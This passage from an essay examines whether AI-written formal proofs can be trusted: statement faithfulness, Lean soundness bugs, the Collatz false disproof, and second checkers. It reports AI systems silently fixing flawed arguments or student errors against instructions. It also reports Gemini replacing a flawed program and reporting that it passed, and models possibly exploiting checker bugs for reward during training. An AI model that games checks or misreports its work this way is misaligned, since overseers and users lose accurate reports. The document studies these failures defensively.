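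That evidence is stronger against some errors than others. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described a different group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But if the definition of one family were too loose, the list would include groups that don't belong, and the theorem would become easier to prove. In the extreme case, every finite simple group would satisfy the loose definition and the theorem would be trivial. A person checking the 5,600 lines should therefore look hardest for definitions that are too loose.

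### A formal proof that differs from the written one

A formal statement can match a paper's main theorem while the formal proof differs from the one in the paper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean repository on the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids. Both show that an initially smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that this establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem. The formalization took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours.

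*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the manuscript with the Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript solves a differential equation on a two-dimensional torus and bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker because it requires a smoother input.

The extra derivative comes from a difference between the proofs. Both proofs break the input into waves, each with a frequency *k*. If *m* + 4 derivatives of the input are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Solving the equation can multiply a wave by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by up to |*k*|^*m*. So the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a lemma that requires 1/|*k*|⁴, so it needs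 one more derivative. The Lean proof also reaches a different bound on a pressure term by a substantially different argument.

None of this undermines the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Avigad and colleagues also have little doubt about the result, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But the mismatch does undermine the inference from "Lean checked the theorem" to "the paper is right". Anyone who cites Lemma 8.6 in another proof relies on a bound that the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish. Under the combined view, people can leave gaps in an explanation because the certificate covers the theorem, but the certificate doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

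A smaller example from the same paper shows how this happens. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written "proof" relies on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles, it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. An AI system that keeps revising until the checker accepts its work has an incentive to repair a bad argument, even when the user wanted to know whether the original was sound.

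*LeanSide* (2026) measured this effect in a system that formalizes students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, which makes incorrect steps about eleven times as likely to be misrepresented. This is a problem for teachers, who need the incorrect steps to be represented faithfully. In 12 cases the system had silently corrected a small error, such as a missing transpose, because Lean would not otherwise compile the step. It did so despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

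Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That limits any program meant to handle every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers. Their experiment is more encouraging, because an AI model found the discrepancy in under four minutes once they pointed it to Lemma 8.6. Careful labelling would also help, as in *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which states that its formal proof follows the written one at some steps, differs at others and does not check the written proof.

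### From mathematics to software

Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem is supposed to say, but programmers often agree only roughly on what a program should do, and even a simple requirement can be hard to state in full. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so the specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Some proofs cover only what happens if the program finishes, and such a proof can be given even for a program that runs forever.

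*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a case where an AI changed the program instead of the specification. An early version of Google's Gemini was asked to test a deliberately flawed sorting program. It rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it had passed. The same can happen with a proof if an AI system simplifies a complicated program while translating it into Lean. The developers would then have a valid proof about the simplified version instead of the program they run.

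The essay also explains why a more thorough specification does not by itself solve the problem. A proof about a program may need to describe the compiler, the processor and, if the program controls a nuclear reactor, how the reactor's temperature changes. Each addition brings the formal statement closer to what people care about but gives reviewers more to read, and some additions describe physical behaviour that nobody knows exactly.

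Written rules raise the further problem of ambiguity. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translated traffic and wildlife rules into formal logic. A program tested each translation by checking whether the rule kept its meaning on a round trip through ordinary language. Without seeing the test results, one author judged whether the formal versions of 25 rules captured the originals. The judgements broadly agreed with the tests, though the authors treat this as only a rough indication. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can hide an error. If an AI system takes "vehicle" to exclude bicycles when translating in both directions, the rule will come back unchanged even though the formal version is wrong.

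### When nobody can define "safe"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components that together would give an overseer a guarantee about how an AI system behaves in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some bound. The verifier can also check individual outputs, so people may not need to understand how the AI system works inside.

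Suppose an AI system controls a warehouse robot. The world model could describe the robot's brakes and how fast people walk, and the specification could require the robot to stay below a certain speed within two metres of a person. Both sides of the argument could agree that this is worth verifying. Specifications become harder to write as the meaning of "safe" broadens. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize, such as the robot's speed limit. For broader concepts, level 4 uses neural networks to connect words to physical situations, so people must again place some trust in a learned system.

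They admit that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how. Forbidding advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids the need for some of that detail, but only if someone can reliably find out what the chatbot believes.

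Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term, mainly because proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

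Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that no world model is exact by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is 99% after 100 steps but only 37% after 10,000. The formula requires a known ε, and nobody knows how to find it for a model of people's reactions to advice.

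They also point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem. They add that an AI system capable of reliably carrying out dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. That argument is weaker, because an AI system could predict enough to carry out one harmful plan without anyone having a model that covers every harmful effect, which a guarantee of safety would require.

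Dickson's essay also considers a machine that synthesizes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful might require simulating a human body for years, but by 2022 researchers had simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter replied that this is a straw man, because supporters of provable safety had proposed a narrower property, such as that the machine cannot synthesize certain pathogens. That property is much easier to state and check, but it is a weaker claim than the original. It leaves out pathogens that nobody has listed, which are the ones that worry people most about advanced AI.

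The essay also objects that the receiver can't easily tell whether the machine they are dealing with is the one the proof describes. Necula's proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the receiver has the program and checks the proof against it. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has only the company's word for which system is answering, and a physical machine may differ from the one in the proof because of a defect or a hidden modification.

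The essay predicted that AI would help find proofs but would not do much for modelling and specification until superintelligence arrived. The software proofs of 2026 largely fit that prediction. Claude proved properties of programs on a formal model of a processor, a device designed to follow exact rules. That is real progress on modelling computers, but nobody has a comparable model of a person reading a chatbot's advice.

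*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of the approach, describes extracting the method that a neural network had learned for addition, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving that it adds all numbers correctly. The specification was easy because everyone agrees on what addition means. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written from within the field, calls applying formal methods directly to a learned model a "nonstarter" because the proofs would take too many resources. That objection doesn't apply when the verifier checks the system's outputs instead. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, partly because even simple forms of an AI system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, a standard mark of computational difficulty. But people often solve ordinary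 instances of NP-complete problems, so this doesn't rule out useful checks. The vagueness of "harm" is a bigger obstacle because faster computers wouldn't remove it.

### Is a statement easier to check than a proof?

Supporters of formal proof can accept most of this and still argue that reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question*, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." This reply is convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, where people had to read only a few lines built on Mathlib's vetted definitions instead of 17 million lines of proof. Even for the finite simple groups, people need to read only about 2% of the imported library.

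However, a statement with fewer lines isn't always easy to check. The reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study read individual textbook statements, which are much simpler than the definition of a sporadic group. On 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time on whether the Lean version was faithful. Three reviewers scored the matrix example 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Most reviewers also missed two errors that Lean later confirmed. One was a missing condition, a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

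The reply fails more seriously when the definitions are new, because the reader can't rely on anyone else's past use of them. It also fails for software whose specification has to describe a processor or a reactor, because the statement gets longer as the guarantee covers more. A reader can understand every line of a specification of safe conduct for an AI system and still not know whether it is right, because people haven't agreed on what it should say.

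In mathematics, at least, researchers can measure how often AI-written formal statements are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from four textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that it was well formed in Lean, and if two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore unfaithful to the textbook.

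Compiler feedback, which lets a model see Lean's error messages and try again, made the model more productive and its successes less trustworthy:

| GPT-5.2 on 227 statements | Compiled | Accepted by the judges | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With compiler feedback only | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The number of accepted translations almost tripled, but the share of compiled translations that were rejected rose from 17% to 37%. The feedback helped the model fix errors that Lean can detect, but it left or introduced others that Lean can't.

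Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but two AI models later reviewed these and classified only four as real errors. One of Claude's errors implied that there is only one group with four elements, up to relabelling, when there are two. These results do not give the models' overall error rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training.

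As translators improve, false alarms become a bigger problem. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and misses 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, about 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, the figure drops to about 8%. About eleven of every twelve rejections are then false alarms, and an overseer who keeps finding them may stop looking carefully and miss a real error.

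A more decisive study would use research-level claims that need new definitions and have reviewers examine accepted translations as well as rejected ones. Two recent projects provide some of the material. *MathAtlas* (2026) covers graduate-level mathematics and tests whether definitions, as well as theorems, keep their meaning. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) links individual phrases in 460 items to the corresponding formal expressions, so a reviewer can see which phrase went wrong. Researchers could also plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, even in long chains of new definitions, the case for relying on formal proof would be much stronger.

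Lean can also help with the comparison. If two people or AI systems separately translate the same claim, a prover can try to show that the two formal statements are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, including 67 pairs that were written differently. A proof of equivalence rules out a slip that only one translator made, such as writing f for g. But equivalent statements can still share an error, especially if similar models wrote both, and failure to find a proof doesn't show that the statements differ.

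Such studies can measure mistranslation only where people agree on the right translation. If reviewers disagreed about a formal version of "never give harmful advice", the translation might be bad, or the reviewers might mean different things by "harmful". An overseer would have to decide what "harmful" means before an error rate could be meaningful.

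## Can the proof checker be trusted?

Even if a formal statement is exactly right, its proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checked it. On Xena, Buzzard says two opposite views of the proof checker Lean are both too simple, and what people found in Lean's code during 2026 supports him. Some people think a paper with Lean code is definitely correct, because that is how Lean works. Others put little weight on Lean proofs because Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false, and they expect it to have more that AI systems will exploit.

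### The regress objection

A proof checker is a program, so anyone who relies on it also relies on other programs and the hardware that runs them. A compiler translates the checker's source code into machine instructions, a runtime system manages its memory, a library does its arithmetic, an operating system loads it and a processor executes it. A fault in any of these could make the checker accept a bad proof, and any software used to check them could also be faulty. This is the *regress objection* that DeMillo and Lipton raised against Lean.

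In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. When it compiles a new version of itself, it also inserts the instructions for both tricks. The attacker can then delete those instructions from the source code, and every later version of the compiler will still have them. Somebody who reads all the source code of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong. Reading the source code of Lean's kernel likewise can't reveal a back door inserted by the compiler that builds it.

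Nobody has reported a back door of this kind in Lean, but ordinary faults outside the kernel's code have caused trouble. The release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026) describe a memory fault in Lean's runtime that an attacker could have used to prove a false statement on a machine with enough free memory. They also warn of bugs in older versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text, which led Lean to put its usual blue tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security firm found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

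The regress has no natural end, but an overseer only needs to know how likely it is that every layer and every checker will let the same false proof through. Using checkers that share as little software as possible makes this less likely. For instance, the memory fault in Lean's runtime did not affect the independent checker nanoda, which does not use that runtime.

### Why one false theorem is enough

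A bug in a spreadsheet may spoil one figure and leave the rest intact. A soundness bug is more dangerous because, in the logic that mathematicians use, a single contradiction proves everything. Suppose a checker accepts proofs of both p and "not p", and let q be any statement at all:

1. From p, infer "p or q".
2. From "p or q" and "not p", infer q.

Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof, and a rule that lets anyone with a proof of `False` prove any other statement. That statement could be the Riemann hypothesis, its negation or the claim that a certain program never crashes. People who find a soundness bug therefore usually demonstrate it with a short proof of `False`.

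An exploitable soundness bug damages the argument that a certificate is worth the same whoever made it. That argument holds only if *m*, the fraction of wrong proofs that pass the check, is tiny for every author. An author who knows how to exploit the bug can get any wrong proof accepted, so *m* is 1 for that author even if it is close to zero for everyone else. The receiver then has to ask who wrote the proof and whether they might have cheated.

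A soundness bug undermines only the proofs that rely on it. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can rerun it on the old proofs, and it will reject the ones that relied on the bug.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception despite extensive searching.

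On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of `False` and reported the soundness bug in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

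The bug concerned *inductive types*, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers are an example, since each is either zero or the successor of another. When one such definition occurs inside another, the kernel converts the combination into a simpler form, and part of the definition could drop out in the process before the kernel had checked it. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

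Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof, but because of different bugs. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated gap, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which had been fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. The disproof worked because the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected was one that the old nanoda accepted. Many people took the episode to mean that nanoda had been useless as a second checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote two days after the Lean bug was fixed that nanoda "was also fooled", which is true of the copy that accepted the disproof but makes it easy to infer that both programs had the same bug. Lean (2026) confirmed in the release notes for version 4.32.2 that nanoda "does not suffer from the same bug", and urged users who might receive dishonest proofs to update both programs.

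One proof exploited two unrelated bugs found within days of each other, which is suspicious. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested instead that models had just become good enough to find bugs of this kind. Either way, a second checker protects much better against accidents than against a determined author. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger two separate bugs at once, but an author who knows of both can write a proof that exploits them.

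The checker lean4lean gives a clearer example of a shared error. Mario Carneiro, who wrote it, closely followed the official code for inductive types and reproduced its bug. He was working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura believes that completing that part would have exposed the bug.

### What the search for bugs found

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found in Lean that summer, mostly with help from AI. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean (2026) had released version 4.32.1 to fix a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more.

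| Fixed in 2026 | Where the fault was | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | Checking the proof with Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel, inductive types | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| By 1 August | Kernel, several mistakes that took six fixes | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, its memory of earlier comparisons | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, its test for whether an expression is a statement | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
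| 21 August | Lean's runtime | Nanoda |
| 21 August | The GMP arithmetic library | Any checker that doesn't use GMP |

People who rely on a second checker should worry most about the bug in the test for statements. Lean's developers report that nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel. They don't mention a second, unrelated bug like the one in the Collatz case, and their remark that lean4lean probably doesn't have "this bug" suggests that nanoda had the same bug as the kernel. The official kernel also contained another copy of the faulty test, so the developers had to fix it in two places.

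Paulson wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The bugs that OpenAI found weaken this objection, because nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted. But people had built most of those proofs to demonstrate bugs they already knew about. Paulson could still say that nobody has used an independent checker to catch a false proof that someone had presented as real. This may be because such proofs hardly exist, in which case the record is weak evidence of how well the checkers would perform.

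The table also doesn't show how many bugs remain. A burst of discoveries can mean that a program still has many bugs, or that people have finally searched hard enough to remove most of them. Breitner describes a short spike in discoveries, which also affected other proof assistants, after years in which people had found very few. That fits the second explanation better, but the next generation of AI models may find bugs that current models missed.

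### Treating the author as an attacker

Lean is unusually easy to extend. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, programs that run while Lean processes the file and can write proofs, add notation or change how Lean reads the rest of the file. Mathematicians use metaprograms to automate tedious steps, but a dishonest author can also use them in many ways to make a file appear to prove something it doesn't.

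The Collatz disproof used a metaprogram to pass its definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions and would have rejected this one. Some users therefore suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker has other ways to bypass that part of Lean, so the kernel must be able to reject bad input by itself. He is right about the kernel, and his argument applies the de Bruijn criterion.

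Lean's manual distinguishes *honest* proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from *malicious* ones, whose authors may try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which means that the user should choose checks strong enough to withstand an attack, not that any particular AI system is accused of one. The blue tick marks in the editor are enough for an honest proof, but the manual recommends Comparator, ideally with external checkers, for one that may be malicious.

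Comparator first runs the author's code in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits how the code can affect the rest of the computer. It then exports the resulting definitions and proofs to a plain data file, and the checkers read only that file. This export would have blocked the bug of 22 July, which an attacker could exploit only by running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. It would not have blocked the Collatz bug, because the exported data was itself bad. Lean's developers note that such bugs affect Comparator too, unless the user also runs a checker such as nanoda.

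In October 2026 Lean made these precautions much easier to take, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A single command now exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if it detects memory corruption. De Moura asks users to report any disagreement between the kernels to Lean's developers.

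### More checkers or a smaller kernel

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by encouraging people to write more checkers. By December 2026 their test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36, according to Breitner. An attacker who wanted a false proof to pass them all would have to find an input that every one mishandles.

The 36 checkers are not all independent, though. Some copy code from others, as lean4lean did, and programmers who work separately may misunderstand the same difficult rule. The risk of shared errors is greater if the official kernel's behaviour is the only complete description of what a checker should accept, because someone writing a new checker may then reproduce the kernel's mistakes on purpose. As with human reviewers, an additional checker is less useful the more errors it shares with the others.

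Paulson prefers a kernel that leaves less to check. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, whereas Isabelle and HOL Light derive them from a few simple principles. These derivations are extremely tedious to program, but a mistake in them can't make the system prove something false, because their code lies outside the kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though by his account far fewer than some other systems. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and describes Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice.

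Paulson also thinks that proof objects are a waste of memory. In Robin Milner's design for earlier proof assistants, the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system can discard each step once the kernel has approved it. Paulson compares storing the steps for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

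His argument for small kernels is strong, and the summer's bugs support it, since the official kernel's code for inductive types repeatedly caused trouble. His argument against proof objects is weaker when the author and the receiver don't trust each other. Without a proof object, the receiver must either believe that the author ran the proof assistant properly or run the author's proof script, which is a program. A proof object is data, so the receiver can check it without running the author's code, and can keep it to check again years later with a better checker.

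In August 2026 Breitner brought some of Paulson's approach to Lean by releasing a tool called lean-inductive-models. It rebuilds any inductive type from a few very basic ones and supplies proofs that the rebuilt version follows the right rules. Lean's developers report that it catches both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built using the kernel's faulty cache of comparisons.

### Checkers with their own proofs

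Breitner regards more checkers as a stopgap. He thinks the real solution is a *verified checker*, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working on one for years with lean4lean. In the summer of 2026 Breitner wanted something sooner, and on 30 July he asked Claude to help him build a *verifying* checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory. It would have shown that each particular proof was sound, but not that the checker always works.

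After a few weeks the program could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. It had to carry long statements about sets alongside every Lean expression, and it often repeated checks just to write its justifications. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax". A verified checker avoids this work because its developers prove once, in advance, that every step it might take is sound.

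He then supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. The consistency proof translates Lean into set theory. Each statement becomes a set, which is empty if the statement is false, and a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, so con-leche can't accept one as long as the set theory is consistent. De Moura reports that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

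This guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the translation is consistent, and Lean can't remove that assumption by proving its own consistency. It also depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. This dependence is only partly circular, because the bug would have to affect this particular proof, and anyone who is worried can check the proof with a different program. The compiler also has to translate con-leche correctly, which Thompson's example gives reason to doubt.

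To guard against compiler faults, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. He then used a tool named Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. If Lean's compiler or runtime has a fault that affects con-leche, the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same one, so running both checkers makes a false proof much less likely to pass. Users must still trust the underlying operating system and processor, which both checkers may share, but they can run the checkers on different machines.

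Con-leche was able to process the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but as proofs grow, it may become practical to run fewer checkers. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current method of exporting an entire project and rechecking it won't work at that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed. Until they succeed, users may skip the extra checkers for proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

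### Do AI systems exploit these bugs without being asked?

AI systems can find soundness bugs when people ask them to. It is harder to establish whether one would exploit a bug on its own initiative to get credit for a theorem it couldn't prove. Breitner has seen no agent do so, and says the supposed examples were publicity stunts in which somebody made an agent look sneaky. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable. The quirks he meant ranged from contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem to real soundness bugs. But AI systems were worse at finding soundness bugs then, before the discoveries of 2026.

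De Moura's warning about reinforcement learning, by contrast, is a reason to doubt the checker. When developers reward a model for each proof that Lean accepts, a soundness bug is the most valuable shortcut, because the model can use the same trick to prove any theorem. A model that happened to find such a bug would be rewarded for using it, and further training would make it use the bug more often.

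These views are compatible, because Breitner and Rute mostly see proofs that people have chosen to share. If a model exploited a bug during training, its developers would find out first and might fix it without telling anyone. They could check for this by mixing false statements into the training problems, since only a model that was exploiting a bug would "prove" them.

Max von Hippel, a researcher in formal methods and security, suspects that this kind of cheating may already have happened. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by searching for them, or found some because a model had exploited them in training. De Moura describes Selsam's work as a deliberate search, which explains many of the bugs, but others could still have come to light through training. Von Hippel does not count the Collatz disproof as an example of this cheating. He says Kumar used the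 bug "cheekily" to help launch a company that uses Candle, which Kumar co-authored.

### A bet on whether a false proof will get through

After the Collatz episode, von Hippel bet $256 against a programmer who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The loser will pay a charity that the winner chooses. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happen within a year of their announcement:

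- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it and discuss it on the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims an important result.
- The proof turns out to be flawed, either because it exploits a fault in Lean or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.
- People take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

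The two bettors both expect that people will find more soundness bugs and that some AI system will cheat. They disagree about how quickly experts would notice.

Von Hippel argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, because it can grade proofs automatically, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. A model that has learned to get past both Lean and the systems that monitor it could probably fool many people too. He has also learned from his work in security not to assume that any system is safe. He cites Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of its chips, to show that even hardware may not behave as programmers assume.

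His opponent thinks that an attack would be hard to hide. The tools for interfering with Lean have distinctive names, which an investigator can often find with a simple text search. A false proof that exploits the kernel also has to pass through the exported data file. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways, and a trick that gets past one program often fails under another kind of inspection. For example, the bad definition from the Collatz disproof, if written as ordinary Lean code, would produce an error message before it reached the kernel. A programmer could automate this test and apply it to every definition in a suspicious proof.

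He worries most about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since AI systems can easily produce 100 million lines of code. He admits he has thought less about misleading formal statements. This is a significant gap, because checking definitions takes mathematical judgement, and none of his methods for exposing tricks in the code would show that a definition in a new field is slightly too loose.

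The Collatz disproof came fairly close to meeting the conditions. It could get past Comparator, and three days went by before Gopinathan isolated the bug. But few experts would have believed it in the meantime, and von Hippel himself says anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. A false proof of a theorem that experts already expect to be true would arouse much less suspicion.

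The result of the bet could have several explanations. If von Hippel wins because of a misleading formal statement, that won't be evidence against Lean's kernel. If he loses, experts may have caught every false proof quickly, or nobody may have published one worth their attention. He would also lose if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year, because the bet requires someone to discover the flaw.

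## How often do human and AI reviewers catch errors?

The bet over Lean depends on how quickly experts would notice a false proof. With ordinary written proofs, they have sometimes taken decades.

### Errors in the work of trusted authors

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal for work that rested partly on a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own research, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. He couldn't save the lemma, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications.

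In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main theorem of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov. He couldn't identify the faulty step in their proof, so it was unclear whether the proof or the counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013, when he found the error in the proof.

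Nautilus counts two errors in about 60 papers and calls this "not a bad margin". Voevodsky was more troubled by why nobody had noticed. He concluded that readers seldom check a complicated argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be right. Thurston's colleagues had good reason to rely on his reputation, but readers who rely on a reputation instead of checking the work stop producing the evidence that would justify it.

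This is one man's account of his own field. After the logician Harvey Friedman asked what others in the field thought of such cases, Urban (2014) defended the account as evidence in *formal proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Friedman's question matters because the figure of two in 60 includes only the errors that somebody found. Voevodsky's papers also had more careful readers than most, so the same errors in an obscure paper might still be undetected.

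Formalization has exposed other old gaps. *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof* (Wheeler, 2024) describes how Antoine Chambert-Loir found the error while translating mathematics into Lean. Mathematicians quickly fixed it. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (QOSHE, 2026) reports that Scott Kominers had taught a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann dozens of times before Axiom Math's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. The colleagues Kominers called were unsurprised and thought Aumann knew. The headline calls the proof "broken", but experts may knowingly pass over an assumption they consider harmless, which nobody did with Voevodsky's false lemma.

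### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a possible error is really an error. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *r* is larger than *c*, but 5 + 27 = 32 is an exception, because *r* is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such triples have *c* greater than *r* raised to that exponent.

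In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of the abc conjecture, based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, in four papers totaling more than 500 pages. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and reported that the proof breaks down between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki rejected their criticism, and a Kyoto journal published the proof in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

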